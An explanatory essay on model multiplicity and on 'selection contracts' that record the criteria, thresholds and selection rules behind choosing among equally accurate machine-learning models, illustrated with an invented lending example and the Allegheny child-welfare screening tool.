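# Selection contracts and audit trails for value judgements in choosing machine-learning models

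## Why choosing a model is a value judgement, and what a selection contract records

A selection contract is a dated record that an organisation makes when it chooses a machine-learning model. It records the criteria for the choice, the thresholds a model had to meet, the models that met them, the rule used to pick one of them, the reasons, and the person who approved the choice. Banks, hospitals and prisons use models to estimate things like how likely a borrower is to default or a released prisoner to reoffend. They can usually train many models that estimate about equally well but still differ in how they treat people. Choosing among them is therefore partly a normative decision, one that data alone cannot settle because it depends on what people value and how much. The contract lets people who were not involved find out later what the organisation decided and why.

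### From a case to a decision

A predictive model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers. To build one, a lender collects records of past loans. Each record lists facts about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and whether the applicant repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the numbers until the formula's output fits the known outcomes as closely as the method allows, and a loss function measures the remaining misfit. For a new applicant, the model returns a score, such as a 12% risk of default, and a cut-off turns that score into a decision. With the same model, this applicant gets the loan if the lender refuses everyone above 15%, but not if it refuses everyone above 10%.

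Because the cut-off can move, lenders often judge the ranking on its own, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a loan that defaulted) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) collects earlier results on a public dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, where a logistic regression reached 0.801, a neural network 0.792 and a random forest 0.757. Different kinds of model also relied on different facts. The logistic regression depended most on how much of their revolving credit people had used, while a set of boosted decision trees depended heavily on an external risk rating.

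### Why there is rarely one best model

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this phenomenon the Rashomon Effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses to one crime give conflicting accounts. He imagined a search for the best five predictors out of thirty in a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible five-variable equations, and generally many of them come within 1.0% of the lowest error. He printed three such equations, which had almost no variables in common and gave different pictures of which variables mattered, and asked which was better. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, takes the effect to imply that a good fit cannot show which model generated the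 data.

Parikh sorts the causes of multiplicity by whether more data would remove them. Some multiplicity is statistical, because a finite, noisy sample cannot separate models that a larger one would. Some is structural, because the loss has several minima or because nobody measured a fact that matters. For example, a lender's files don't show whether an applicant will lose her job next year, and more files of the same kind wouldn't either. The rest is procedural and comes from random seeds, early stopping and the decision to consider only certain kinds of model.

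To say which models count as equally good, one needs a margin. Write F for the kind of model under consideration, L(f) for the loss of a model f on the data, and L* for the lowest loss that any model in F reaches. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L* }

The tolerance ε sets how much worse than the best model a model may perform and still qualify. At ε = 0, only models tied for best qualify. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses ε = 0.15 on Californian house prices, where the best model had a squared error of 0.200. The limit was 0.200 × 1.15 = 0.230, and 16 models passed. Many papers, including Parikh's, add the tolerance to the best loss instead, which would have put the limit at 0.350. Readers therefore need the author to state which form a tolerance takes in order to interpret it.

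A wider tolerance admits more models, but they do not necessarily disagree more. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which the training methods that produced the largest sets of acceptable models did not produce the most conflicting predictions, and disagreement levelled off at moderate tolerances. Loss is also only part of what makes a model acceptable. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers and found that most work defines the set by loss alone. They propose comparing models on several metrics, each with its own tolerance, which better suits an organisation with more than one aim.

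### How many predictions change

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured the effect on data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will return to prison. They collected records of about 17,500 releases, trained simple scoring formulas on the earlier ones, and tested the formulas on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Ten searches from different starting points yielded 78 models. Each model's training loss was within 0.01 of the loss of the best model its search started from, and all 78 had similar gaps in error rates between groups.

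All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the test group. For the other 30% or so, the prediction would have depended on which model the prison service installed. Most of these people had scores near the cut-off. Two models picked at random still agreed on 91% of the whole group, because they disagreed on only about three in ten of the people whose predictions varied.

The 91% depends less on the number of models compared. Pairwise agreement stayed stable when Singh and Castillo drew samples of 5 to 25 models, whereas unanimity gets harder with every model added. Both numbers may still understate how much models can disagree, because all 78 models were trained on the same releases. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on artificial data in which half the cases had outcomes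 as random as a coin toss. Models trained on one shared sample gave similar predictions for those cases, so much of the conflict went undetected until 200 models were trained on resampled data, which revealed most of it.

They also suggest calculating a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models on the minority side. If three of five models would approve an applicant and two would refuse, the applicant's conflict ratio is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5.

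How often equally good models disagree varies a good deal with the task. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on medical images, in batches of 50. The models in each batch differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiments, a statistical test distinguished only two models from the best in their batch. Yet the models in a batch disagreed on between 1.2% of cases, for one model type on blood cells, and 50%, for another on breast ultrasound.

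When a person reads the score before deciding, a changed prediction may not change the outcome. The lack of evidence on how often it does motivated *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions. When a lender approves loans automatically, no one reviews the score before the decision.

Better models reduce disagreement only up to a point. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved to a larger network, disagreement fell on the tasks where accuracy rose and barely changed elsewhere. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor. But they point out that real models are far from it, and that the complexity that improves accuracy can also make a model more sensitive to chance differences in training. Loan defaults are noisy enough that a lender should still expect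 to have several models to choose from.

### Freedom, and the duty that comes with it

Deciding how to treat contested cases requires a value judgement. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the average of ten models trained for accuracy alone, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, rose only from 70.0% to 70.6%. The policies are nearly equivalent by that measure, but their errors affect different people. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their policy reduces public safety.

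Black, Raghavan and Barocas had drawn the general lesson four years earlier. If many models are equally accurate, a developer can pursue fairness, robustness or ease of explanation without giving up accuracy. But the developer can no longer justify a refusal by saying "We chose the most accurate model", because other models were just as accurate. If the installed model refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved, she can ask why she must accept its decision, and the developer must be able to give a reason other than accuracy.

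They distinguish arbitrary choice from random choice. A developer who deliberately draws lots has made a decision and can defend it, whereas one who installs whichever model ranked first, without noticing that there were others, has not made a decision.

One objection comes from Creel and Hellman, whose work Black and colleagues discuss. They hold that arbitrariness in one lender's decisions matters little if other lenders would decide differently, and that the harm comes when every lender uses the same model and refuses the same people. But US credit laws seem designed to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant can borrow elsewhere. The objection has some force for a single applicant near the cut-off, but much less when the models differ in how they treat a whole group, because that difference is the lender's policy, whatever its competitors do.

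### The lender's five finalists

In this invented example, a lender has trained many models and narrowed them to five. The approval ratio in the table is the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group, so 1 would mean equal rates. Profit is the lender's estimate.

| Model | AUC | Approval ratio | Profit per 1,000 applicants ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
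| M1 | 0.792 | 0.74 | 118 |
| M2 | 0.789 | 0.81 | 115 |
| M3 | 0.786 | 0.86 | 112 |
| M4 | 0.781 | 0.90 | 107 |
| M5 | 0.774 | 0.93 | 101 |

Out of 1,000 random pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, M1 ranks about 792 correctly and M5 about 774. If the lender approves half of the more favoured group, an approval-rate ratio of 0.74 means it approves 370 of every 1,000 applicants from the other group, and a ratio of 0.93 means it approves 465.

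Whether the five models are "equally good" depends on the tolerance. If the loss is 1 − AUC, the share of pairs ranked wrongly, M1 is best at 0.208. M2 is 1.4% worse, M3 2.9%, M4 5.3% and M5 8.7%. A tolerance of 5% keeps three finalists, and 10% keeps all five. The answer also depends on the size of the test set, since a gap of 0.003 in AUC may be noise on a small one.

No finalist beats another on every column. Each step down the table lowers ranking quality and profit but raises the approval ratio. Going from M1 to M2 costs about $430 of profit per 1,000 applicants for each hundredth added to the ratio. That figure rises to $600 from M2 to M3, $1,250 from M3 to M4, and $2,000 from M4 to M5. A lender willing to give up as much as $500 per hundredth should stop at M2, while one willing to give up $1,500 should go on to M4. The data determine how much profit each step costs, but not how much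 the lender, or anyone else, ought to be willing to give up.

Applying the legal term "less discriminatory algorithm" also requires a value judgement. The term means a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between protected groups. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a system has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory algorithm that performs equally well almost always exists. M2 looks like one compared with M1. M5 may or may not be one, depending on how much profit a model can lose and still serve the purpose "about as well".

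### What goes into a selection contract

A selection contract binds its author only by recording a statement that others can later hold the author to. It is not a legal contract, and the term is not settled in law or machine learning. The lender's contract would have these fields.

| Field | What the lender enters |
|---|---|
| Date | The time of the entry, and the time at which the evaluation results came in |
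| Criteria | What counts in the choice and how the lender measures it: AUC, approval ratio and profit, each with its test data |
| Thresholds | The worst acceptable value on each criterion |
| Qualifying models | The candidate pool (the models actually trained and evaluated before the choice) and the feasible set (those in the pool that meet every threshold) |
| Selection rule | How one model emerges from the feasible set, for instance the highest profit or the highest approval ratio |
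| Reasons | Why these criteria, thresholds and rule, and what the lender gave up by adopting them |
| Approver | The person who answers for the choice |

The contract is one item in a longer audit trail, a time-ordered set of records of events and decisions that a later reader can use to reconstruct who did what. The trail also includes training logs, test results and the minutes of the meeting where someone argued for M4.

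The closest precedent for a selection contract is the "meta-rule" that Black and colleagues proposed in 2022. A meta-rule is a set of requirements beyond accuracy that a model must meet to be considered, with a written justification for each. In their loan example, a model must be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity as input, and have near-equal true positive rates across demographic groups. They also want developers to record the limits on money, staff and data that ended the search early, so that an outsider can judge whether the effort was reasonable.

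Several models may satisfy a meta-rule, and the paper offers three ways to proceed when they do: let these models vote on each case, draw one at random for each case, or draw one at random and use it for everyone. A selection contract records all this, along with a date, a named approver and the list of candidate models.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) is another source for the habit of recording the process as well as the model. It starts from English administrative law, in which a court reviewing a public decision looks at how the authority reached it, from before the decision through to its effects. Cobbe, Lee and Singh want the same for automated decisions in companies and public bodies, with records at each stage from commissioning to later investigation. They argue that much of the obscurity around these systems is unintentional, because the people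 involved never thought the organisational part worth writing down. They also warn that indiscriminate records can overwhelm a reader. A selection contract addresses both problems fairly narrowly, by covering only the choice of one model from several.

Many of the fields come from model documentation. The *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, compiles what earlier proposals by Mitchell and colleagues and by Arnold and colleagues ask developers to report, including performance measures, decision thresholds, evaluation data and test methods. Partnership on AI adds that selecting a metric "requires ethical choices" and that teams should set aside time to document why they selected it. This applies to the lender's approval ratio, one of many fairness measures. But such documentation mostly describes the chosen model. Someone who read only M2's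 documentation could learn its approval ratio, but not that M3 had a ratio of 0.86 for another $3,000.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) offers a general test of whether a decision record contains enough. The record must be true, and someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, challenge it, and either derive it again or see exactly why that is impossible. The test suits value judgements well because it allows for decisions that nobody can derive again. The lender cannot prove that a 0.01 change in approval ratio is worth $1,000, but it can record that this was a judgement and who made it.

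### Three questions for an auditor

Someone reviewing the lender's choice a year later may want to know whether the lender followed its rule, whether it set the rule before seeing the results, and whether the choice served the lender's stated value. People treat all three as "compliance", but each requires different evidence, and a lender can pass one test and fail another.

Applying the rule takes only arithmetic. Suppose a contract requires the most profitable model with an approval ratio of at least 0.80. In the table, that model is M2, so if M3 is running in production, the lender did not follow its rule.

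Now suppose the lender wrote that contract after looking at the table. A floor of 0.70 selects M1, 0.80 selects M2, 0.85 selects M3, 0.90 selects M4 and 0.92 selects M5. Anyone who prefers one of these models can set a floor that selects it, and an auditor who checks only the arithmetic will find that the lender followed the contract in every case. The contract's date therefore matters, as does pre-registration, which means fixing and dating a plan before seeing the results it governs. *Record Sufficiency* treats when a record was made as a fact about the record, not about the decision, and an auditor needs evidence of that time beyond the lender's word.

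The third answer is mostly not in the file. If the stated value was fair access to credit, the approval ratio measures it only loosely, because an approved loan may still carry terms that the borrower cannot meet. A manager who followed a rule set early could install M3 and leave the less favoured group with more defaults than before, when breaking the rule to install M4 might have served that group better.

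## Turning stated values into criteria, thresholds and a selection rule

A lender that says it values fair access to credit still has to decide what fair access means, how to measure it, how much is enough, and what to do when several of its five finalist models provide enough. Someone else could reasonably make each of these decisions differently. Stating the value does not by itself rule out any of the models.

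| Step | What the lender decides | What another lender might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Access to credit should be fair | Access to credit should be as wide as possible |
| Concept | Two groups of applicants get loans at similar rates | People who would repay get loans at similar rates, whichever group they belong to |
| Measure | Approval ratio among test applicants | Gap between the groups in the share of repayers refused |
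| Threshold | At least 0.80 | At least 0.90 |
| Rule | Of the models that qualify, take the one with the highest ratio | Of the models that qualify, take the most profitable |

When a contract lists these steps separately, critics can identify which one they disagree with. A critic who thinks 0.80 is too low can still accept everything above that row, while one who thinks fairness concerns only people who would repay will object to the approval ratio at any threshold. The ratio also depends on the cut-off that turns risk scores into refusals, so the lender has to set the cut-off before comparing models.

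### Inductive risk

Any cut-off produces some errors, and a stricter one replaces errors of one kind with errors of another. Philosophers of science discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In a passage that Wavell quotes, Rudner compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, and the claim about the drug should require much more evidence.

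*Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) uses studies of dioxin to extend the argument to decisions researchers make before they reach a conclusion, such as how to characterise their data. A lender makes such a decision when it chooses whether to count a borrower who is 60 days behind as having defaulted. If it does, its model will learn to refuse some people who pay late but do pay.

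The standard of evidence for a model depends on the stakes of its use. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares two models that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses for family services. One scores reports of child maltreatment, where a false alarm can help to separate a family unjustly and a missed case can end in a child's death. The other, Hello Baby, helps the county offer early support to families. *AI Mismatches* judges moderate-quality data good enough for Hello Baby because the county does not use that model to decide whether to remove a child.

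One objection to Rudner is that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A credit model seems to work this way, since it returns a risk of default and the lender sets the cut-off. The lender can therefore postpone setting the cut-off, but that does not mean it can avoid value judgements until then. If it has five finalists, it has to choose which model's probabilities to use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an "omnipredictor", whose predictions allow decisions nearly as good as those of any model in a comparison class, for every loss function in a given set. People who weigh errors differently could share one, but someone would still have to choose the outcome to predict, the comparison class and the set of loss functions.

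### Deriving the cut-off

Let p be an applicant's chance of default, C_R the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, and C_D the cost of approving someone who defaults. A refusal is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_R. An approval is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_D. Refusal is cheaper when

p × C_D > (1 − p) × C_R

which rearranges to

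p > C_R / (C_R + C_D)

If C_R is 1 and C_D is 5, the lender should refuse applicants whose risk is above 1/6, or about 16.7%. If C_D is 3, the cut-off is 25%. An applicant with a 20% risk gets the loan only in the second case.

The lender's accounts supply only part of the ratio. Suppose it loses $5 when a borrower defaults and forgoes $1 of profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Those figures leave out the harm to the refused applicant, who may lose a car, and then a job, without the loan. If the lender adds 67 cents to C_R to account for that harm, the cut-off rises from 0.167 to 0.25. Defaulting also hurts borrowers, and counting that harm in C_D would lower the cut-off again. How much to add on either side is a normative decision, even if the lender adds nothing.

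The formula works only if the scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 20% of applicants with a score of 20% default. A high AUC does not guarantee this, because AUC measures only how well the scores rank applicants.

In criminal justice, estimates of the costs vary so much that the formula gives very different thresholds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as flagging someone who will not reoffend. The threshold for flagging someone is a risk of about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15.

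### Why "fair" needs a named measure

Chouldechova's main result concerns a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

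To see how, take the lender's refusals. The base rate p is now the share of a group that would default. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters whom it approves. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Chouldechova shows that in any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

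Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 applicants, but the base rate is 0.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Group A has 300 defaulters, and the lender refuses 180 of them. Those 180 make up 60% of its refusals, so it refuses 300 people in all, including 120 of the 700 who would have repaid, or 17%. In group B, the lender refuses 120 of 200 defaulters and 80 of 800 repayers, or 10%. Refused applicants are equally likely to be defaulters in both groups, but a repayer in group A is 1.7 times as likely to be refused as one in group B.

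The lender can't remove this difference without creating another. To lower group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping PPV at 0.6, it would have to approve 65% of the group's defaulters instead of 40%. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the model never refuses a repayer. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both.

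The lender's own measure, the ratio of approval rates, gives a different result. The lender approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.875, which is above its floor of 0.80. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Whether lending is more like hiring than like predicting reoffending is also a value judgement.

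The approval ratio has a practical advantage, which is that the lender can calculate it using every applicant. The lender has to estimate the false positive rate because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is a legitimate reason to record for choosing the approval ratio, but the ratio still doesn't measure how the lender treats people who would repay.

### Four kinds of selection rule

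Once the lender has its measures, it can combine them in several ways. Four common kinds of rule can, between them, select any of the five finalists.

| Kind of rule | Version | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, then one objective | AUC within 0.010 of the best, approval ratio at least 0.80, then highest ratio | M3 |
| Thresholds, then one objective | The same, but AUC within 0.015 of the best | M4 |
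| Thresholds, then one objective | AUC within 0.010, ratio at least 0.80, then highest profit | M2 |
| Strict priority order | Highest AUC, with the ratio and then profit to break ties | M1 |
| Strict priority order | Highest ratio, with AUC and then profit to break ties | M5 |
| Weighted sum | Profit plus $1,000 for each hundredth of approval ratio | M3 |
| Random choice | A draw among models that pass the 0.010 and 0.80 thresholds | M2 or M3 |

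The lender adopts the rule in the first row. The best AUC is 0.792, so a model needs at least 0.782, and M1, M2 and M3 meet that threshold. M1 fails on its approval ratio of 0.74. That leaves M2 and M3 in the feasible set, and M3 has the higher ratio.

Any floor up to 0.86 would select M3 under this rule, so the tolerance decides the outcome, not the floor of 0.80. M4 has an approval ratio of 0.90 but misses the AUC limit by 0.001, a difference that could easily be sampling error. With a tolerance of 0.015, M4 would qualify and be selected. If the lender instead maximised profit last, any tolerance of 0.003 or more would select M2, and the floor would decide the outcome. Readers looking for the lender's value judgement should therefore look most closely at the thresholds on whatever the rule does not maximise. The floor is still useful under the lender's rule because, if no model reached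 0.80, the lender would have to train more models or openly change its contract and could not install the best of a poor set.

A tolerance measured from the best model also depends on which models the lender trained. If the lender had never trained M1, the best AUC would be 0.789 and the limit 0.779. M4 would then qualify and be chosen, even though M1 could never have been chosen under the rule.

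A strict priority order suits an organisation that would not accept any loss on its first criterion for any gain on the others. Few organisations mean this when they say that accuracy comes first. Exact ties are rare in numbers with three decimal places, so the second criterion almost never affects the choice. Rounding makes ties more likely. To two decimals, M1, M2 and M3 all have an AUC of 0.79, and the approval ratio then selects M3. But rounding is a form of tolerance, so the contract should include a justification for it, as for any other tolerance.

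With a weighted sum, the lender has to state an exchange rate between profit and approval ratio. At $1,000 per hundredth of approval ratio, M3 scores 198, M4 197 and M2 196 (in thousands of dollars per 1,000 applicants). M3 wins at any rate between $600 and $1,250, so people who disagree about the exact rate can still agree on the model. But enough profit can make up for any approval ratio, however low, unless the lender adds a floor.

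Some teams avoid stating how much of one criterion they would give up for another. Instead, they rescale each criterion so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add the results. If the lender does this with AUC and approval ratio, M3 wins with 1.30 against 1.23 for M4. Without M1, which was not going to win, M3 and M4 tie at 1.22. The method still sets a trade-off between the criteria, but that trade-off depends on which losing models are in the pool.

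Drawing lots makes sense when the qualifying models are equally good by every criterion the lender cares about. M2 and M3 have different approval ratios, 0.81 and 0.86, and a draw would leave that difference to chance. If the lender drew a model separately for each applicant, the ratio would be about 0.835, provided both models approve the same share of the more favoured group. Averaging the two models' scores avoids the lottery but creates a sixth model. The lender would have to measure that model's AUC, approval ratio and profit, because its approval ratio may not be the average of the other two.

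### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect in Allegheny County have used a model to help decide which reports to investigate. The county still uses it, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The model scores a report from 1 to 20, and its design documents are unusually explicit about the judgements behind that score.

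In Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), the developers of the first version write that the county may be justified in acting when the risk of future harm passes a threshold that is "admittedly normative and context-specific". But they had no direct record of harm. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, and for most reports the county had no very meaningful definition of confirmed maltreatment. They chose instead to predict two outcomes, each over a two-year period: whether someone would report a child again after the county declined to investigate, and whether a child would go into foster care after the county investigated.

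Both outcomes depend on what callers and officials do as well as on what happens to the child. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) dropped the prediction of repeat reports from the tool's second version because high scores could reflect custody disputes and because Black children were most overrepresented at the initial report stage.

The first version also had a threshold score above which staff had to investigate unless a supervisor overrode the requirement. The developers set the threshold to capture as many children who had died or nearly died as possible, because those cases were the county leadership's greatest priority. The group above the threshold contained 49% of those cases and 24% of all reports.

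The decision about race comes close to a full entry in a selection contract. The county had decided that the model could use race if this substantively improved accuracy. The developers compared versions with and without race, and both put 49% of the deaths and near-deaths in the mandatory group. The version with race was somewhat better at separating children who later went into foster care from those who did not. But with race, the Black share of the mandatory group was 3.76 times that of the low-risk group, compared with 2.66 times without it. The developers described a trade-off between precision and concerns about racial bias, and recommended leaving race out. They also warned that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, were highly correlated with race. The entry lacks a statement of how large an improvement would have counted as substantive.

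The developers gave weaker reasons for other choices. They cut more than 800 variables to 112 by keeping those whose estimated effects were large enough relative to their uncertainty, using two cut-offs they describe as "rather arbitrary".

For the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared several kinds of model, and LASSO, random forests and XGBoost were nearly tied. LASSO is a regression that sets many of its weights to zero, while the other two combine many decision trees.

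| Measure | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Reports flagged as high risk | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Reports leading to foster care that the model flagged | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Risk of foster care if flagged, relative to unflagged: Black children | 3.10 | 2.72 | 2.54 |
| The same for non-Black children | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.33 |

A rule that maximised AUC would have selected the random forest. One that maximised the share of foster care cases flagged would have selected XGBoost, which also flagged the most families. One that minimised the difference between the last two rows would have selected LASSO, which the team chose. They cite its accuracy for the high-risk group, its similar accuracy for Black and non-Black children, and the difficulty of debugging the tree-based models once in use. These reasons are sensible, but the team did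 not state how much each one counted, so nobody can derive the choice from them.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, obtained data and model weights from the county and retrained a later variant of the second version. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes another rule within the LASSO procedure. The developers chose the heaviest penalty on the model's weights that kept AUC within one standard error of the best. Much like the lender's rule, this applies a threshold and then optimises one objective, in this case simplicity rather than the approval ratio.

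The ACLU's researchers then removed all data on juvenile probation, and AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Among families with a probation record, the share labelled high risk would have fallen by over 10%. They conclude that using the probation data was a policy choice, because the models' AUCs did not differ meaningfully. They also examined the county's practice of giving each household the score of its highest-scoring child. Under the high-risk policy, which combines that score with the children's ages, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of others.

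The county defends the tool on grounds of accuracy. *Response to Ethical Analysis* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) endorses the view of the county's outside ethicists that declining to use the most accurate way of predicting risk would raise serious ethical problems. The ethicists were comparing the tool with unaided staff, and the argument is persuasive for that comparison. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) also cites research estimating that, among the highest-risk reports, the tool cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. But a case for using a model instead of none does not help to choose between models with AUCs of 0.739 and 0.737. The ACLU and the county could both be right, because the ACLU compares the tool with other possible designs, while the county compares it with what came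 before.

Changing a threshold can also change the policy, even if the model stays the same. In 2019 the tool recommended against investigating if the score was 10 or lower and every child was at least 12. By 2024 it did so if the score was 12 or lower and every child was at least 7. The change spares more families an investigation but accepts more risk of missing a younger child in danger. These thresholds may matter more than small differences in the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones, though even then they seldom changed a decision to match the score.

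### Who should decide

Many public bodies don't make these choices. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies buy predictive software as they would buy equipment, and so let the vendor decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives. When Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing in Wisconsin, the courts could not establish how the software took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design choices as policy decisions, made with stated reasons, expert advice and public participation.

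Technical staff still influence decisions that are left to officials. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. The lender's analysts are in a similar position. They had reduced many models to five before any manager saw the table, so managers could not choose a model that the analysts had left out.

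The people a system affects also have a claim to be heard. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) proposes a method for finding out what they consider fair, to use alongside community engagement and impact evaluation. But consultation may not produce agreement. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* cites the philosophers Holman and Wilholt, who think it unreasonable to expect public deliberation to produce one set of priorities that everyone supports equally. A selection contract therefore names an approver to decide when people still disagree.

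The role of values is limited, whoever decides. The same paper reports Douglas's later view that values may help to set how much evidence is enough but may not directly settle whether a claim is true. A manager who cares strongly about access may therefore increase what the lender will give up for a higher approval ratio, but she may not leave out the month of test data in which M4 lost money.

A private lender could reasonably have analysts show what each option costs and a senior manager set the cost ratio, the thresholds and the selection rule. Applicants have no vote in this arrangement, so their influence depends on the law, consultation and what the lender tells them.

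### Whether disclosure helps outsiders

The ACLU's researchers could quote the developers on arbitrary cut-offs and test the effect of particular data because the county had published its methods and handed over weights and records. Such disclosure is rare. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Brauneis and Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states about their algorithms. Only Allegheny County supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to address or what would count as success.

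The call screeners who used the scores every day benefited less. Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges research in which screeners did not know what data the scores used or how the model weighted them, despite training. Some reran the tool with slightly altered inputs to work it out. A methodology report on a website had not reached these staff, and it is even less likely to reach a family under investigation.

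The county and its critics also disagree about what disclosure could achieve. In discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, most responses to such tools were negative. The county regards many of the concerns as unjustified and notes that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. If the county is right, better information should reduce opposition. But some participants wanted the money to go to families instead, and wanted families to have more say in how the county uses the technology. These are disagreements about priorities, so more evidence about accuracy might not change anyone's mind. Disclosure can still help people see which kind of disagreement they have, but only if someone with authority has to respond to what they say.

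A refused applicant's lawyer can do little with a disclosure that the lender "balanced fairness and profitability". If she has the rule and the table of finalists, she can work out that a tolerance of 0.015 would have selected M4, and ask the lender why it chose 0.010.

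## Recording which models could have been chosen

The lawyer can ask only about models she knows of. If the lender's analysts trained a model with an approval ratio of 0.88 and dropped it before they drew up the table of finalists, she won't find it there. She also won't find a model that the lender could have trained the following week. She needs a record of the search to ask whether the lender had a better option than the five in the table.

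### Three sets of models

The Rashomon set includes near-best models that nobody has trained. The candidate pool contains only models the lender trained and evaluated, including those its analysts dropped. The feasible set (here M2 and M3) consists of the models in the pool that meet every threshold.

A contract normally lists the pool and the feasible set but not the Rashomon set, which is usually impossible to list. A logistic regression has continuous weights, so infinitely many tiny changes to them give other models that perform almost identically. Simpler kinds of model are finite in number but still far too numerous to train one by one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 yes-or-no facts allow about 8.4 billion billion decision trees with up to four questions in a row.

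To check whether the lender could have chosen M4, a reader can change the tolerance and apply the rule again to the recorded results. The claim that the lender could have chosen a fairer model that it never trained depends instead on how the lender searched and what that kind of search can rule out.

### Enumeration, sampling and directed search

A lender using small decision trees can list nearly the whole Rashomon set. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, builds trees from the top question down. Before it explores a possible question, it uses a quick method to complete the rest of the tree, and it abandons the question if the completed tree makes too many errors. On a credit dataset of 30,000 records, PRAXIS took 26 seconds to find trees of depth five or less that came within 3% of the best. The only exact method that finished took 18 hours. PRAXIS can miss trees because the quick method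 is not always optimal, but it found more than 98% of them on average on each of the 22 datasets that had an exact list for comparison.

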